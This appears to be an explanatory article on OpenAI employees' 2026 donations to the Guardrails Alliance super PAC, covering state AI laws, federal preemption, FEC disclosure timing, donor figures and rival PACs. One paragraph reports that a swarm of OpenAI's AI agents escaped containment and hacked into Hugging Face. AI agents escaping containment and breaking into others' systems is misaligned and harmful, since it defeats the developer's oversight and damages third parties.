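# OpenAI employees' donations to the Guardrails Alliance super PAC

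## The event, the dispute over AI rules, and how super PAC money is disclosed

In July 2026, the magazine Wired reported that seven employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and one former employee had given money to Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that backs candidates who want stricter rules for artificial intelligence. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the current employees gave more than $215,000, including $200,000 from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. Guardrails Alliance exists partly to counter Leading the Future, a much richer political network that opposes many such rules and has received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

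The two groups are on opposite sides of an argument about who should regulate AI, and that argument started in the state capitals.

### State laws and the push to override them

In mid-2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, but several states had passed their own AI laws. The laws relevant here cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

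California's legislature acted first, passing SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to guard against catastrophic harms and keep the means to shut the model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over serious damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In September 2025, he signed Wiener's SB 53, a narrower law that relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish the framework they use to assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which state assembly member Alex Bores co-authored and Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places similar safety and reporting duties on the largest developers.

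Parts of the industry wanted Congress to override the state laws with a single national standard, which is known as preemption. The case for preemption is that a developer releases the same model in every state, so the strictest legislature can end up setting the rule for everyone, and a company that answers to several legislatures may face conflicting definitions and deadlines. OpenAI made a similar argument against SB 1047 in August 2024, when it wrote to Wiener that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government.

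The case against preemption is mostly about timing. Preemption removes state laws on the day it takes effect, even if Congress has not replaced them, so supporters of those laws wanted to keep them until a strong federal law existed. Some would also accept a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further. Politicians often call this "a national standard", but they also use that term for a federal law that sets a maximum.

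In 2025 a House budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with almost nothing to replace them. OpenAI and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz both supported the moratorium (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute in New York, noted that the moratorium's backers had already signaled plans for a new version. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so anyone who wanted a general override still needed Congress.

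Very few people in this dispute say they oppose all regulation. Leading the Future says it supports federal rules and opposes policies it believes would stifle innovation, according to Fearn. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) describes the group's objection as one to regulations that "unduly constrain or delay" AI development, so its position depends heavily on what counts as "unduly". By October 2026, OpenAI's executives were stepping up their public calls for federal safety rules. Brockman and five other technology executives had also signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump, which included a promise to work with independent auditors.

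Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what people expect Congress to do. Those who expect a serious federal law soon can regard the state laws as a temporary nuisance, while those who expect a weak law, or none, will see preemption as a way to have no binding rules at all. Both groups have a reason to care who is elected to Congress, and Bores and Wiener were both running for seats in 2026.

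### Why a gift can be so large

An individual can give up to $3,500 per election directly to a candidate in 2025–26, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that receives and publishes campaign-finance reports. The primary and general elections count separately, so one person can give a candidate at most $7,000 over the cycle, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. An ordinary political action committee (PAC), which passes money on to candidates, can take up to $5,000 a year from each person.

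A super PAC is a committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, corporations and unions and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two court rulings in early 2010 created this arrangement, and the second relied on the first.

*Citizens United v. FEC* concerned a non-profit corporation that had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television shortly before the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for that kind of message. The Supreme Court had long allowed limits on donations to candidates because a donor might get a promise in return. But on 21 January 2010 it held that spending independent of a candidate, even by a corporation, does not give rise to corruption or the appearance of it. The ban on corporate donations to candidates stayed in place, according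 to the FEC's summary of the case.

*SpeechNow.org v. FEC* concerned people who wanted to pool their money for independent advertising and give more than the $5,000 limit allowed. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them on 26 March 2010. It reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently, so the government has no grounds to limit them. That inference is open to dispute, and a lower court had ruled the other way in the same case, finding that such groups were "uniquely positioned to serve as conduits for corruption" because they could sell access to politicians while remaining formally independent.

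The appeals court also upheld the registration and reporting rules, according to the FEC's account of the ruling. The judges said that the public has an interest in knowing who funds speech about a candidate, and that disclosure doesn't prevent anyone from speaking. If the court had struck down those rules, the OpenAI employees could have given unlimited amounts in secret.

Super PACs spend their money mostly on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines these as spending on messages that expressly urge a vote for or against an identified candidate and are not coordinated with any candidate, campaign or party. Under the FEC's *Coordinated communications* guidance, coordination includes acting at a campaign's "request or suggestion", even without a formal agreement, but a message counts as coordinated only if it meets all three parts of the regulators'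 test. A coordinated advertisement is normally an in-kind contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

Cerón Uribe gave $7,000, the legal maximum, to Bores's campaign and $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores. The campaign could decide how to spend the $7,000 but could have no say in how the super PAC spent the $200,000.

Money given by a third route is much harder to trace. A non-profit organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may do some political work without publishing its donors' names. If it passes money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the non-profit as the source, and the people who funded the non-profit can stay unnamed. Guardrails Alliance and Leading the Future each have a non-profit of this type beside the super PAC. Leading the Future's is called Build American AI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer, for its article *OpenAI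 isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Outsiders have no public donor list against which to check that statement, as they would in the FEC's records for a super PAC. Counts of OpenAI staff who gave to Guardrails Alliance likewise cover the super PAC and may miss anyone who gave to its non-profit.

### From a gift to a public record

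The date of a contribution is the day someone collecting for the committee receives it or, for a card payment, the day the donor signs the authorization or the card is charged. The committee does not report a pledge as a receipt until the money comes in. Once a donor's gifts to a committee pass $200 in a calendar year, the committee must record the amount, the date, and the donor's name, address, occupation and employer, according to the FEC's *Recording nonconnected PAC receipts*.

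After the reporting period closes, the committee files a report that lists each of these larger gifts as an itemized contribution. The FEC puts the entries into a public database, which anyone can search by details such as a donor's name or employer.

A PAC may file quarterly or monthly in an election year. The dates below are for quarterly filers and come from the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* and *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)*.

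| Report | Period covered | Due |
|---|---|---|
| April quarterly | 1 January to 31 March | 15 April 2026 |
| July quarterly | 1 April to 30 June | 15 July 2026 |
| October quarterly | 1 July to 30 September | 15 October 2026 |
| Pre-general | 1 to 14 October | 22 October 2026 |
| Post-general | 15 October to 23 November | 3 December 2026 |
| Year-end | 24 November to 31 December | 31 January 2027 |

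Quarterly filers must file the pre-general report only if they have general-election spending to disclose. If a committee doesn't file one, its post-general report starts at 1 October. Similar reports can be due before primaries. A new committee's first report must cover all its activity, including anything before it registered, so money given to Guardrails Alliance in the weeks before its June 2026 launch must be disclosed. Monthly filers generally report by the 20th of the following month, according to the FEC's monthly calendar, so the wait is shorter than for quarterly filers.

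If a super PAC files quarterly, a gift made on 30 June appears in the report due on 15 July, 15 days later, while a gift made on 1 July appears in the report due on 15 October, 106 days later. The donor or the committee can tell a reporter before the report is filed, so a newspaper can correctly name a donor in July even though the gift won't appear in the FEC database until the autumn.

When Wired's story appeared, the committee's July filing confirmed only some of the OpenAI employees' gifts. According to Fearn, Guardrails Alliance supplied two more names and said that at least three more current employees would appear in later reports. A month later, Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, counted two OpenAI workers among the committee's donors and put their combined gifts at $205,000. The two counts need not conflict, because a count based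 on the July filing would miss anyone whose gift arrived after 30 June. In July, the evidence for those later gifts was the word of the committee or the donors. That is decent evidence, since a committee that invented donors would soon have to file a report that didn't list them, but it is weaker than a filing, which is legally required and gives each gift's amount and date.

A super PAC's spending often becomes public before its donors do. According to the FEC's reporting guidance, a committee that makes independent expenditures may have to report them within 24 or 48 hours, depending on the date and the amount. Voters in the general election of 3 November 2026 could learn within days that a super PAC had bought advertisements against a candidate, but if the super PAC filed quarterly and received the money on or after 15 October, the report naming the donor was not due until a month after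 the election.

### What the employer line means

Each itemized contribution from an individual has a line for the donor's employer, which the committee must ask the donor to provide. If the donor does not answer, the committee still complies with the law as long as it can show that it made its "best efforts" to find out, according to the FEC. Some entries are therefore blank or out of date, so a search for "OpenAI" can miss an employee who left the line empty or include someone who has since left the company.

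The line identifies where a donor works. It does not mean that the employer gave the money, approved of the gift or knew about it. If OpenAI itself gave to a super PAC, as the 2010 rulings allow, the committee would have to list the company as the contributor. OpenAI states in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that it has no employee-funded PAC, and that its staff are free to donate in their personal capacities.

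Totals by company need the same care. Transformer's *AI Policy FEC Tracker*, which collects new filings every six hours, groups donors by the employer they list, so its figure for OpenAI combines separate decisions by people who work there. Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future have the same legal status as Cerón Uribe's to Guardrails Alliance because each man gave his own money. Some OpenAI staff asked their managers whether a company's president can really keep his politics separate from the company's. That is a fair question, but it cannot be answered from the employer listed in a filing.

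## Who gave, how much, and what each figure rests on

Wired published Maxwell Zeff's story on 15 July 2026, the day the July quarterly reports were due. The evidence for the gifts came partly from Guardrails Alliance's FEC report and partly from the committee itself. Two days later, Fearn retold the story for the business magazine Inc. and specified which gifts the filing confirmed.

### Adding up the $215,000

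Names and amounts were available in July for four of the seven current employees. Cerón Uribe gave $200,000, and Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe gave $5,000 each, for a total of exactly $215,000. The rest of the "more than $215,000" therefore came from the other three, whose names and amounts the committee did not give.

Guardrails Alliance said those three donors would appear in future disclosures, so each probably gave more than $200, the threshold for listing. That would put the seven employees' total above about $215,600. If the three gave $5,000 each, like most of their named colleagues, the total would be $230,000. There may be more than seven donors, since the committee spoke of "at least three" further employees.

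David Farhi is the only former employee in Wired's story. Fearn attributes the $215,000 to current employees only, and the four named current employees' donations add up to that amount, so the figure excludes whatever Farhi gave.

| Donor | Work | Gift | Evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe | Research engineer at OpenAI; has worked on reducing AI's harms to society | $200,000 | FEC report to 30 June |
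| Gabriel Wu | Researcher at OpenAI | $5,000 | FEC report to 30 June |
| Julie Steele | Alignment researcher at OpenAI | $5,000 | Committee's statement to Wired |
| Jason Wolfe | Alignment researcher at OpenAI | $5,000 | Committee's statement to Wired |
| At least three others | Current OpenAI employees | Not disclosed | Committee's statement to Wired |
| David Farhi | Former OpenAI employee | No confirmed figure | Wired's report |

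Alignment research, the field in which Steele and Wolfe work, is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

### How good the evidence is

The two gifts in the FEC report are close to certain. They total $205,000, the same amount that Pho and Waldron counted for the San Francisco news site Mission Local in August. Their count and Fearn's both come from the FEC report, so the match is good evidence that the reporters read it correctly, but it doesn't independently confirm that the money changed hands. Such confirmation is hardly needed, because the committee was legally required to report the gifts.

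In July, the evidence for Steele's and Wolfe's gifts was the committee's own account. Other filings make that account more credible. A June 2026 version of the OpenAI page on Transformer's tracker, from before the gifts to Guardrails Alliance appeared, lists Steele, Wolfe and Wu as OpenAI employees who had each given $7,000 to Bores and $7,000 to Wiener, both of whom wrote state AI laws. A $5,000 gift from Steele or Wolfe to a super PAC on the same side is what one would expect, although none of this proves that either made one.

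The FEC filings give little detail about the donors' work. They list Steele's occupation as "member of technical staff", a title AI companies give to many kinds of engineers and researchers, and Wolfe's as "researcher". The description of both as working on alignment comes from press coverage, not the filings, and it considerably affected how people interpreted the gifts.

Steele and Wolfe were missing from the July report, although $5,000 is far above the threshold for listing a donor. Their money most likely arrived in the first two weeks of July, after the reporting period had closed and before Wired published. They may instead have promised the money but not yet paid it. Fearn's word "gave" suggests that the PAC had received the money, but the statement that three more employees would appear in future disclosures is consistent with either explanation.

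Anyone can settle this by looking up Guardrails Alliance's FEC filings under its committee number, C00949487. Fearn had its figures to 30 June by 17 July, three days before a monthly filer's June report was due, so the committee seems to file quarterly. If so, its October quarterly report should cover gifts received between July and September, and its post-general report should cover gifts from the last weeks of the campaign.

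Those reports would also include any OpenAI employee who gave after reading Wired's story, so the July count shouldn't be treated as the total for the election. Press coverage in between added little on this point. On 7 October, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) described the committee as instrumental in rallying tech workers but named no new donors.

### Why Cerón Uribe gave

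Fearn reports that Cerón Uribe thinks four years of work on AI safety may come to nothing if it never produces rules that hold private companies accountable. The likely reasoning is that safety researchers develop ways to test a model for dangerous abilities, monitor it and limit the damage if something goes wrong, but usually cannot decide whether a company uses them. These methods take time and money, and if no law requires them, the company can drop them when a competitor gets ahead or a release date slips. Helping to elect legislators who would restrict that choice is one way around the problem.

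One reasonable objection is that safety research would have some value even without new laws, because a model that harms customers is bad for business and may land the company in court. Another is that many of the methods are immature, and a statute that requires today's tests could oblige companies to keep running them after researchers have found better ones.

The second objection is weaker against the laws that states had passed. California's SB 53, for instance, is mostly a disclosure law and lets developers choose their methods, so such a law would not force OpenAI to adopt anything Cerón Uribe invented. It would give outsiders a written standard to compare the company's conduct with, which is at least part of what "accountable" means.

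Both sides could cite events at OpenAI that summer. The company said a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The voluntary agreement Brockman later signed with Trump included a promise that the companies' tools would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Rozen.

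Someone who shares Cerón Uribe's view could point out that a company with its own safety researchers still lost control of its agents, and that its later promise was voluntary. A sceptic could answer that the company disclosed the breach and made the promise without a new federal statute, and that a law can't supply a working containment technique. The main question is whether companies mostly lack the knowledge to make their systems safe or mostly lack enough reason to use what they know. Cerón Uribe's argument holds only if the second is substantially true.

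He also called the donation an "easy" decision because Guardrails Alliance was pushing back against Brockman and other technology billionaires who, in his view, want to keep AI unregulated. Leading the Future rejects that description of its aims. Even if the group is right, a weaker version of his first argument still holds, because a donor could still think that the federal rules it prefers would require too little of companies.

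These are one donor's reasons. Steele and Wolfe also do safety research and may well agree with him, but Fearn reports no explanation from them or from Wu.

### A warning from insiders, or a sign of tolerance

Sneha Revanur, founder and president of the AI-policy group Encode, told Fearn that one reading of the donations is that they are a warning. She said the people who build the technology "have the greatest visibility into current risks and capabilities" and worry that the industry is not on track to get this right. Fearn suggested that the employees' job titles may matter more than the size of their checks.

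Employees at an AI company work with its models before their release and know more than outsiders about how the company handles problems. A $200,000 donation is also stronger evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter, because it costs the donor money.

Revanur spoke of "the very people building this technology", but the known donors are a handful of people at a company that employs thousands. At least three of the four named donors have worked on safety or on AI's harms to society. People who choose that work were probably already more worried about AI than their colleagues, so their donations are weak evidence of what the rest of the company thinks. Seeing a risk up close also doesn't make someone a good judge of which law would reduce it. Revanur isn't a neutral observer either, as Encode campaigned for SB 1047.

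In a second reading, more favorable to OpenAI, she argued that the gifts suggest employees feel able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". The disclosure rules support this reading, because the donors gave even though anyone who gives a super PAC $5,000 should expect to appear in a public database with their employer's name.

Zhao Li, an assistant professor at New York University who studies corporate political activity, gave Mission Local an explanation that depends less on OpenAI's tolerance. Li described the donors as people with strong political opinions, money to give and, presumably, job security. Their skills are hard to replace, which gives them power in the labor market. If that is right, they could oppose the company's president even if the company disliked it, because another laboratory would hire them. Employees with fewer options might feel much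 less free to do so, and a list of donors doesn't show who decided against giving. The three employees who went unnamed in July don't help decide between the two explanations, because they may have been cautious or the committee may have had no reason to name them before it had to.

Pho and Waldron wrote that OpenAI's workers had aligned with the politics of Anthropic, the company's direct competitor. This accurately describes which candidates the two groups of employees supported, but it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI was acting in Anthropic's interest. Cerón Uribe's stated reasons have nothing to do with the rivalry. Guardrails Alliance is also separate from Public First, the network that received most of the money that Anthropic and its staff donated.

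Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not responded publicly to the donations when Fearn wrote. A month later, a company spokesperson declined to comment on Mission Local's figures and pointed to the existing statement on employee giving.

Some of the criticism that followed Wired's story was about Brockman, not the employees. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit that wants more disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that political contributions by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company". Freed thinks boards should consider the damage to a company's reputation when an executive's personal politics overlap with its business or regulatory interests. That concern applies much more to a president than to a research engineer. OpenAI had to explain repeatedly that Brockman's gift was not company policy, a mistake few people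 would make about Cerón Uribe's.

### How large the gifts were

The gifts look large or small depending on what they are compared with. Guardrails Alliance reported receiving $741,777.63 through 30 June and hoped to raise $15 million over the 2026 election cycle. The Brockmans had each given $12.5 million to Leading the Future, whose main super PAC reported receiving $75.8 million by the same date.

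| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two gifts in the FEC report, as a share of Guardrails Alliance's receipts to 30 June | $205,000 ÷ $741,778 | 28% |
| Wu's gift alone, as a share of those receipts | $5,000 ÷ $741,778 | 0.7% |
| The four named gifts, as a share of Guardrails Alliance's goal | $215,000 ÷ $15 million | 1.4% |
| The four named gifts, as a share of Greg Brockman's own payment | $215,000 ÷ $12.5 million | 1.7% |
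| The four named gifts, as a share of both Brockmans' payments | $215,000 ÷ $25 million | 0.9% |
| Guardrails Alliance's receipts, as a share of those of Leading the Future's main super PAC, both to 30 June | $741,778 ÷ $75.8 million | 1.0% |

The first calculation uses $205,000 because Steele's and Wolfe's gifts were not part of the $741,778. On that basis, OpenAI employees supplied more than a quarter of the money in the committee's first report, and nearly all of their share came from Cerón Uribe. Without his money, the committee would have raised about $542,000, with under 1% of it from OpenAI employees. Guardrails Alliance depended on a few large donors, one of whom worked at OpenAI, more than on OpenAI's staff as a whole.

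Greg Brockman's $12.5 million is the fairest single comparison for donations by OpenAI employees, since the other $12.5 million came from his wife. Transformer's tracker also counts only his gift. Its June page shows $12.60 million in political donations from OpenAI employees, including Brockman's $12.50 million. The other donors had given about $104,000 in total, all of it to candidates. Cerón Uribe's gift to Guardrails Alliance was almost twice that amount. The page covers only the committees that Transformer follows, and filings from later in the summer raised the total.

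After June, Guardrails Alliance still needed about $14.3 million to reach its goal. That is roughly 2,850 gifts of $5,000, the amount Wu, Steele and Wolfe each gave, or 71 gifts the size of Cerón Uribe's. The committee was small even among groups on its own side of the argument. Public First's super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter alone, more than four times as much as Guardrails Alliance, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

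The gifts were substantial relative to Guardrails Alliance's spending. The committee spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores, according to Mission Local, and in October it announced $1.2 million of advertising for the general election, according to Curi. The two gifts it had reported by 30 June equal about two-thirds of the first sum or a sixth of the second. These ratios show only the relative size of the gifts, because nobody can trace a donation to a particular advertisement once the money is in a committee's account.

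The gap with Leading the Future kept growing, and by October that network had raised more than $140 million. The four named employees' gifts equal about 0.15% of that amount. The largest change in the balance between the two sides that autumn came when Brockman called off a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future, after what Curi describes as pressure from tech workers. That donation would have been about 116 times the four employees' combined gifts.

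## Guardrails Alliance: founders, funding and claims

Guardrails Alliance launched on 18 June 2026, the week before the New York primary in which Alex Bores sought the Democratic nomination for Congress. Its founders are Shaunna Thomas, who is its executive director, and Leah Hunt-Hendrix. Both came from Democratic organizing, not AI. Thomas had co-founded UltraViolet, a women's advocacy group, and Hunt-Hendrix had co-founded Way to Win, a network of progressive donors.

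TechCrunch's *A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife* reports that the group presents itself as a populist movement funded by small donations from people working in AI. Labor unions also back it, and *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) names parents among its funders. Thomas told the New York Times that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector. Her case for AI rules was therefore at least as much about political power as about the technology.

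### What the group wants from candidates

On its *Who we are* page, Guardrails Alliance promises to publish the donor networks behind deregulation and to support candidates at every level who will pass "meaningful AI safety rules". It does not name a bill or explain what would make a rule meaningful. The page carries the group's name but is on a web host that developers use to preview sites, so it may be a draft.

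That vagueness probably helps hold the coalition together, since its members seem to agree more on who should not control AI than on what the rules should require. The page lists union members worried about their jobs, parents worried about their children, and AI safety researchers, and these groups need different laws. The safety and reporting duties in New York's RAISE Act do little for a worker whose employer replaces her with software. On the day of the launch, Bores shared an advertisement featuring the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Preventing that kind of harm would require yet another kind of law.

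The group became more specific about candidates in the autumn. On 7 October, Guardrails Action, which appears to be the alliance's non-profit arm, warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, the super PAC announced its first general-election advertising, against two Republicans and a Democrat. According to Curi, Leading the Future had backed all three.

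Candidates are judged by their commitments in the letter but by their backers in the advertising, and the results can differ. A candidate can publicly disown a super PAC's spending on his behalf, but he cannot stop it. Leading the Future also supports some people who want regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, noted that the group had spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Some Democrats warned that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

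Choosing targets by their backers makes more sense as deterrence. Thomas told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that the election would test whether candidates who take industry money and oppose real regulation lose, and whether people clearly see the money as a central factor. If both happen, later candidates have a reason to refuse Leading the Future's help, however large. A small group could then counter a rich one without matching its budget, and Thomas had said at the launch that matching it "dollar for dollar" was not the aim. But an election loss has many causes, and if politicians blame a defeat on something else, it won't deter them.

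### How $5 million, $741,778 and $11.7 million fit together

The group's totals seem to conflict. It claimed about $5 million at launch, but its super PAC reported less than $750,000 in receipts up to 30 June, twelve days after the launch. By mid-October the group's total was $11.7 million, although the super PAC had reported only about a fifth of that.

| Date | Amount | What it counts | Where the figure comes from |
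|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2026 | About $5 million | Money at the group's disposal, possibly including pledges and the non-profit's funds | Launch coverage |
| 30 June | $741,777.63 | All super PAC receipts to that date | FEC report |
| 30 September | $1.65 million more | New donations to the super PAC, apparently from July to September | FEC report, mid-October |
| 14 October | $11.7 million | Super PAC and 501(c)(4) together | Axios |

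Constantin attributes both the $5 million figure and the group's goal of raising $15 million to the New York Times, so the launch stories that repeated them are not independent evidence. The super PAC's first report had to include everything it had received, so no more than $741,778 of the $5 million could have been in its account at launch. The other $4.26 million or more was held by the non-profit, or donors had promised it but not yet paid, or the claim was too high. In the first two cases, the claim would be loosely true, but the money would not appear in a super PAC filing.

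The same arithmetic works for October. The super PAC's two reports add up to about $2.39 million ($741,778 + $1.65 million). Subtracting that from $11.7 million leaves about $9.31 million, or 80%.

Some of that money may be traceable. If it reached the super PAC in the first two weeks of October, a later FEC report would list it. Some may still have been pledges. Curi wrote that the group "has raised" the money, in an article that drew on an analysis shared with Axios, but did not say who had prepared the analysis. The public cannot trace any money the non-profit received to its donors. The non-profit's annual tax return will eventually show its total income, but the public version leaves out donors' names.

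Transfers between the two organizations could make the untraceable share larger. For example, if the non-profit had given the super PAC $500,000, at most $1.89 million of the super PAC's receipts would be traceable to outside donors.

By mid-October, the group had raised 78% of its $15 million goal if the goal covers both organizations, or about 16% if it covers only the super PAC. The $14.3 million shortfall at the end of June counted only the super PAC, so it may make the group look further from its goal than it was.

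Most of the $11.7 million had not paid for advertising about candidates by then. The super PAC's spending for Bores and its announced autumn advertising came to about $1.5 million, or 13% of the total, and its own reported receipts were enough to cover that. Tax rules don't allow campaigning to be a 501(c)(4)'s main activity, so much of the non-profit's money would have to go to other work, such as organizing or lobbying.

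### Small donors and corporate money

The filings fit poorly with the claim that the group runs on small donations. Cerón Uribe alone gave 27% of the money the super PAC received up to 30 June. Matching his contribution would take 1,000 people giving $200 each, the most they could give without being listed. The group may well have many small donors, but they did not provide most of its money unless they gave a great deal to the non-profit.

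Union donations also complicate the description. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, cites FEC records and lists two unions among the super PAC's funders, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. A union can reasonably say its money comes from many ordinary workers, but its leaders decide where to send it. Its gift therefore doesn't show that each member chose to support stricter AI rules, as a $20 donation from that member would.

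In July Thomas told Wired that Guardrails Alliance was unusual because it represented a broad set of interest groups and had no large corporate donors. The donors named in press coverage are individuals and unions, which is consistent with the claim about corporate donors. The non-profit, which probably holds most of the money, is harder to check. There is no sign that it received a large corporate gift, but outsiders must rely on the group's statement that it did not.

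Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where their money comes from. The Center was writing about the industry's side, but Guardrails Alliance's non-profit can also keep its donors secret, which is awkward for a group that promises to publish other people's donor networks. The group could answer that AI company employees who give openly may damage their careers, while billionaires take no such risk. That is a good reason to protect a researcher who gives $5,000, but a much weaker one to hide a large gift from an institution or a wealthy donor. The public can't tell which kind of donor supplied most of the $9.31 million.

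"Populist" is more accurate as a description of the group's message. Gage classes it among the "AI Populists", who think the main problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Rich people can hold that view too, as one of the group's expected donors does.

### John O'Farrell's criticism of his former colleagues

John O'Farrell joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2010 as its first outside partner and left in 2026. Wired reported in July that Guardrails Alliance was expected to name him as a donor in its filing that day, but that the size of his gift was unclear.

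A week before the group's launch, O'Farrell (2026) wrote in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, published in the New York Times, that Leading the Future had raised over $125 million and was using it to intimidate politicians who engaged "too aggressively" with AI policy, not to argue for a policy of its own. His main evidence was the $6 million of advertising against Bores, which made little mention of AI. One advertisement claimed that Bores had made his money developing technology for U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which Bores denied. O'Farrell compared this method to that of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry, with heavy support from Andreessen Horowitz, used in 2024 to spend against candidates who favored regulating it.

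The choice of target is better evidence of intimidation than the content of the advertisements, which doesn't establish it alone because campaigns routinely attack opponents on whatever issue they expect to move voters. Leading the Future's first target was Bores, a state legislator best known in this dispute for an AI law, so other legislators could easily draw the conclusion that O'Farrell feared. O'Farrell knows some of the people behind the network well, which gives his judgment of them some weight, but he cited no private conversation or document about its plans.

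O'Farrell also objected to Public First spending more than $3 million to support Bores, although he said he understood the impulse. "Huge political spending is toxic to our democracy," he wrote. He accepted that bad regulation could hold back a valuable technology, and thought the industry should spend its money on AI courses for politicians, trials of AI in public services and independent policy institutes.

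A donation to a super PAC is hard to reconcile with that. In the same essay, O'Farrell disclosed that people who wanted to expose the AI lobby had approached him, and that he might contribute to their "public awareness efforts". Such efforts don't have to involve elections, but a super PAC exists to influence them. His best defense is probably his prediction that voters would come to see candidates who took the industry's money as under its control. If a modest sum spent on publicity makes a much larger sum of industry spending useless, total political spending could fall. Guardrails Alliance relies on the same prediction.

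### Public First: more money and both parties

Guardrails Alliance and Public First both supported Bores and oppose Leading the Future, but they differ in structure, funding and approach to the parties. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is the parent of three super PACs, a lead committee and one for each party, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a database of political spending. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values. A donor who wants AI rules but would never help a Democrat can give to Stewart's committee, and Guardrails Alliance has no equivalent.

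Public First is also much larger. Its non-profit said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Guardrails Alliance had claimed about $5 million less than two weeks earlier.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million and announced the gift itself. This is the clearest funding difference between the two groups, because Thomas says hers has no large corporate donations of this kind. A Public First spokesman said the money was only for educating the public about AI policy, not for political purposes.

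That restriction limits what the $20 million can buy, but the money may still help the network's election work. Suppose Public First Action had planned to spend $30 million on education and $50 million on elections. Anthropic's gift could pay for two-thirds of the education, which would free $20 million of other money for elections. If the group had planned no education spending, the gift would free nothing. Because campaigning by 501(c)(4)s is limited, more spending on education also gives such a group more room to spend on politics.

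By November, Gage was saying that Anthropic had given the non-profit $40 million. A person familiar with the matter had told Axios that the company gave nothing more between the first $20 million and 30 June, so the simplest explanation is that it gave another $20 million after that date. The spokesman was describing the restriction on the first $20 million, and any later gift could have different terms.

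Citation Needed describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. Anthropic is the largest publicly known donor, but on the June figures its $20 million was at most a quarter of what Public First Action had raised. The database also lists about $3.15 million from "Anthropic PBC" to the super PACs, but these were personal gifts from Anthropic employees. The sources of most of the remaining money have not been made public. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the original donors, and called this ironic for a group that wants AI companies to be more transparent. The same criticism would apply to Guardrails Alliance if its non-profit funds its super PAC.

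The groups differ most in their approaches to the parties. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that Public First Action began a campaign in July to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. The project was to cost $15 million, as much as Guardrails Alliance hoped to raise for the whole election cycle. According to Citation Needed's breakdown of $23.3 million in spending by Public First's super PACs, 67% supported Democrats, 28% supported Republicans, 4% opposed Republicans and none opposed Democrats. Public First mostly supports allied candidates, while Guardrails Alliance, after supporting Bores, turned mainly to opposing candidates with industry backing.

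The approaches of Public First and Guardrails Alliance fit different views of the Republican Party. The page in Guardrails Alliance's name cites polling in which 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats say that government has done too little about AI. For Public First, numbers like these are a reason to recruit Republican politicians. Thomas told Curi that "Republican leadership and the Trump administration" are at odds with most Americans on AI, and she wants Democrats to take up the issue boldly. That could win seats for people who favor regulation, but it could also make AI another issue on which Republican legislators vote with their party. Leading the Future has pointed out that AI legislation will need 60 votes in the Senate. Unless Democrats hold that many seats, they will need some Republican votes, and Public First is doing much more than Guardrails Alliance to find Republican support.

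## Leading the Future and the Brockmans' $25 million

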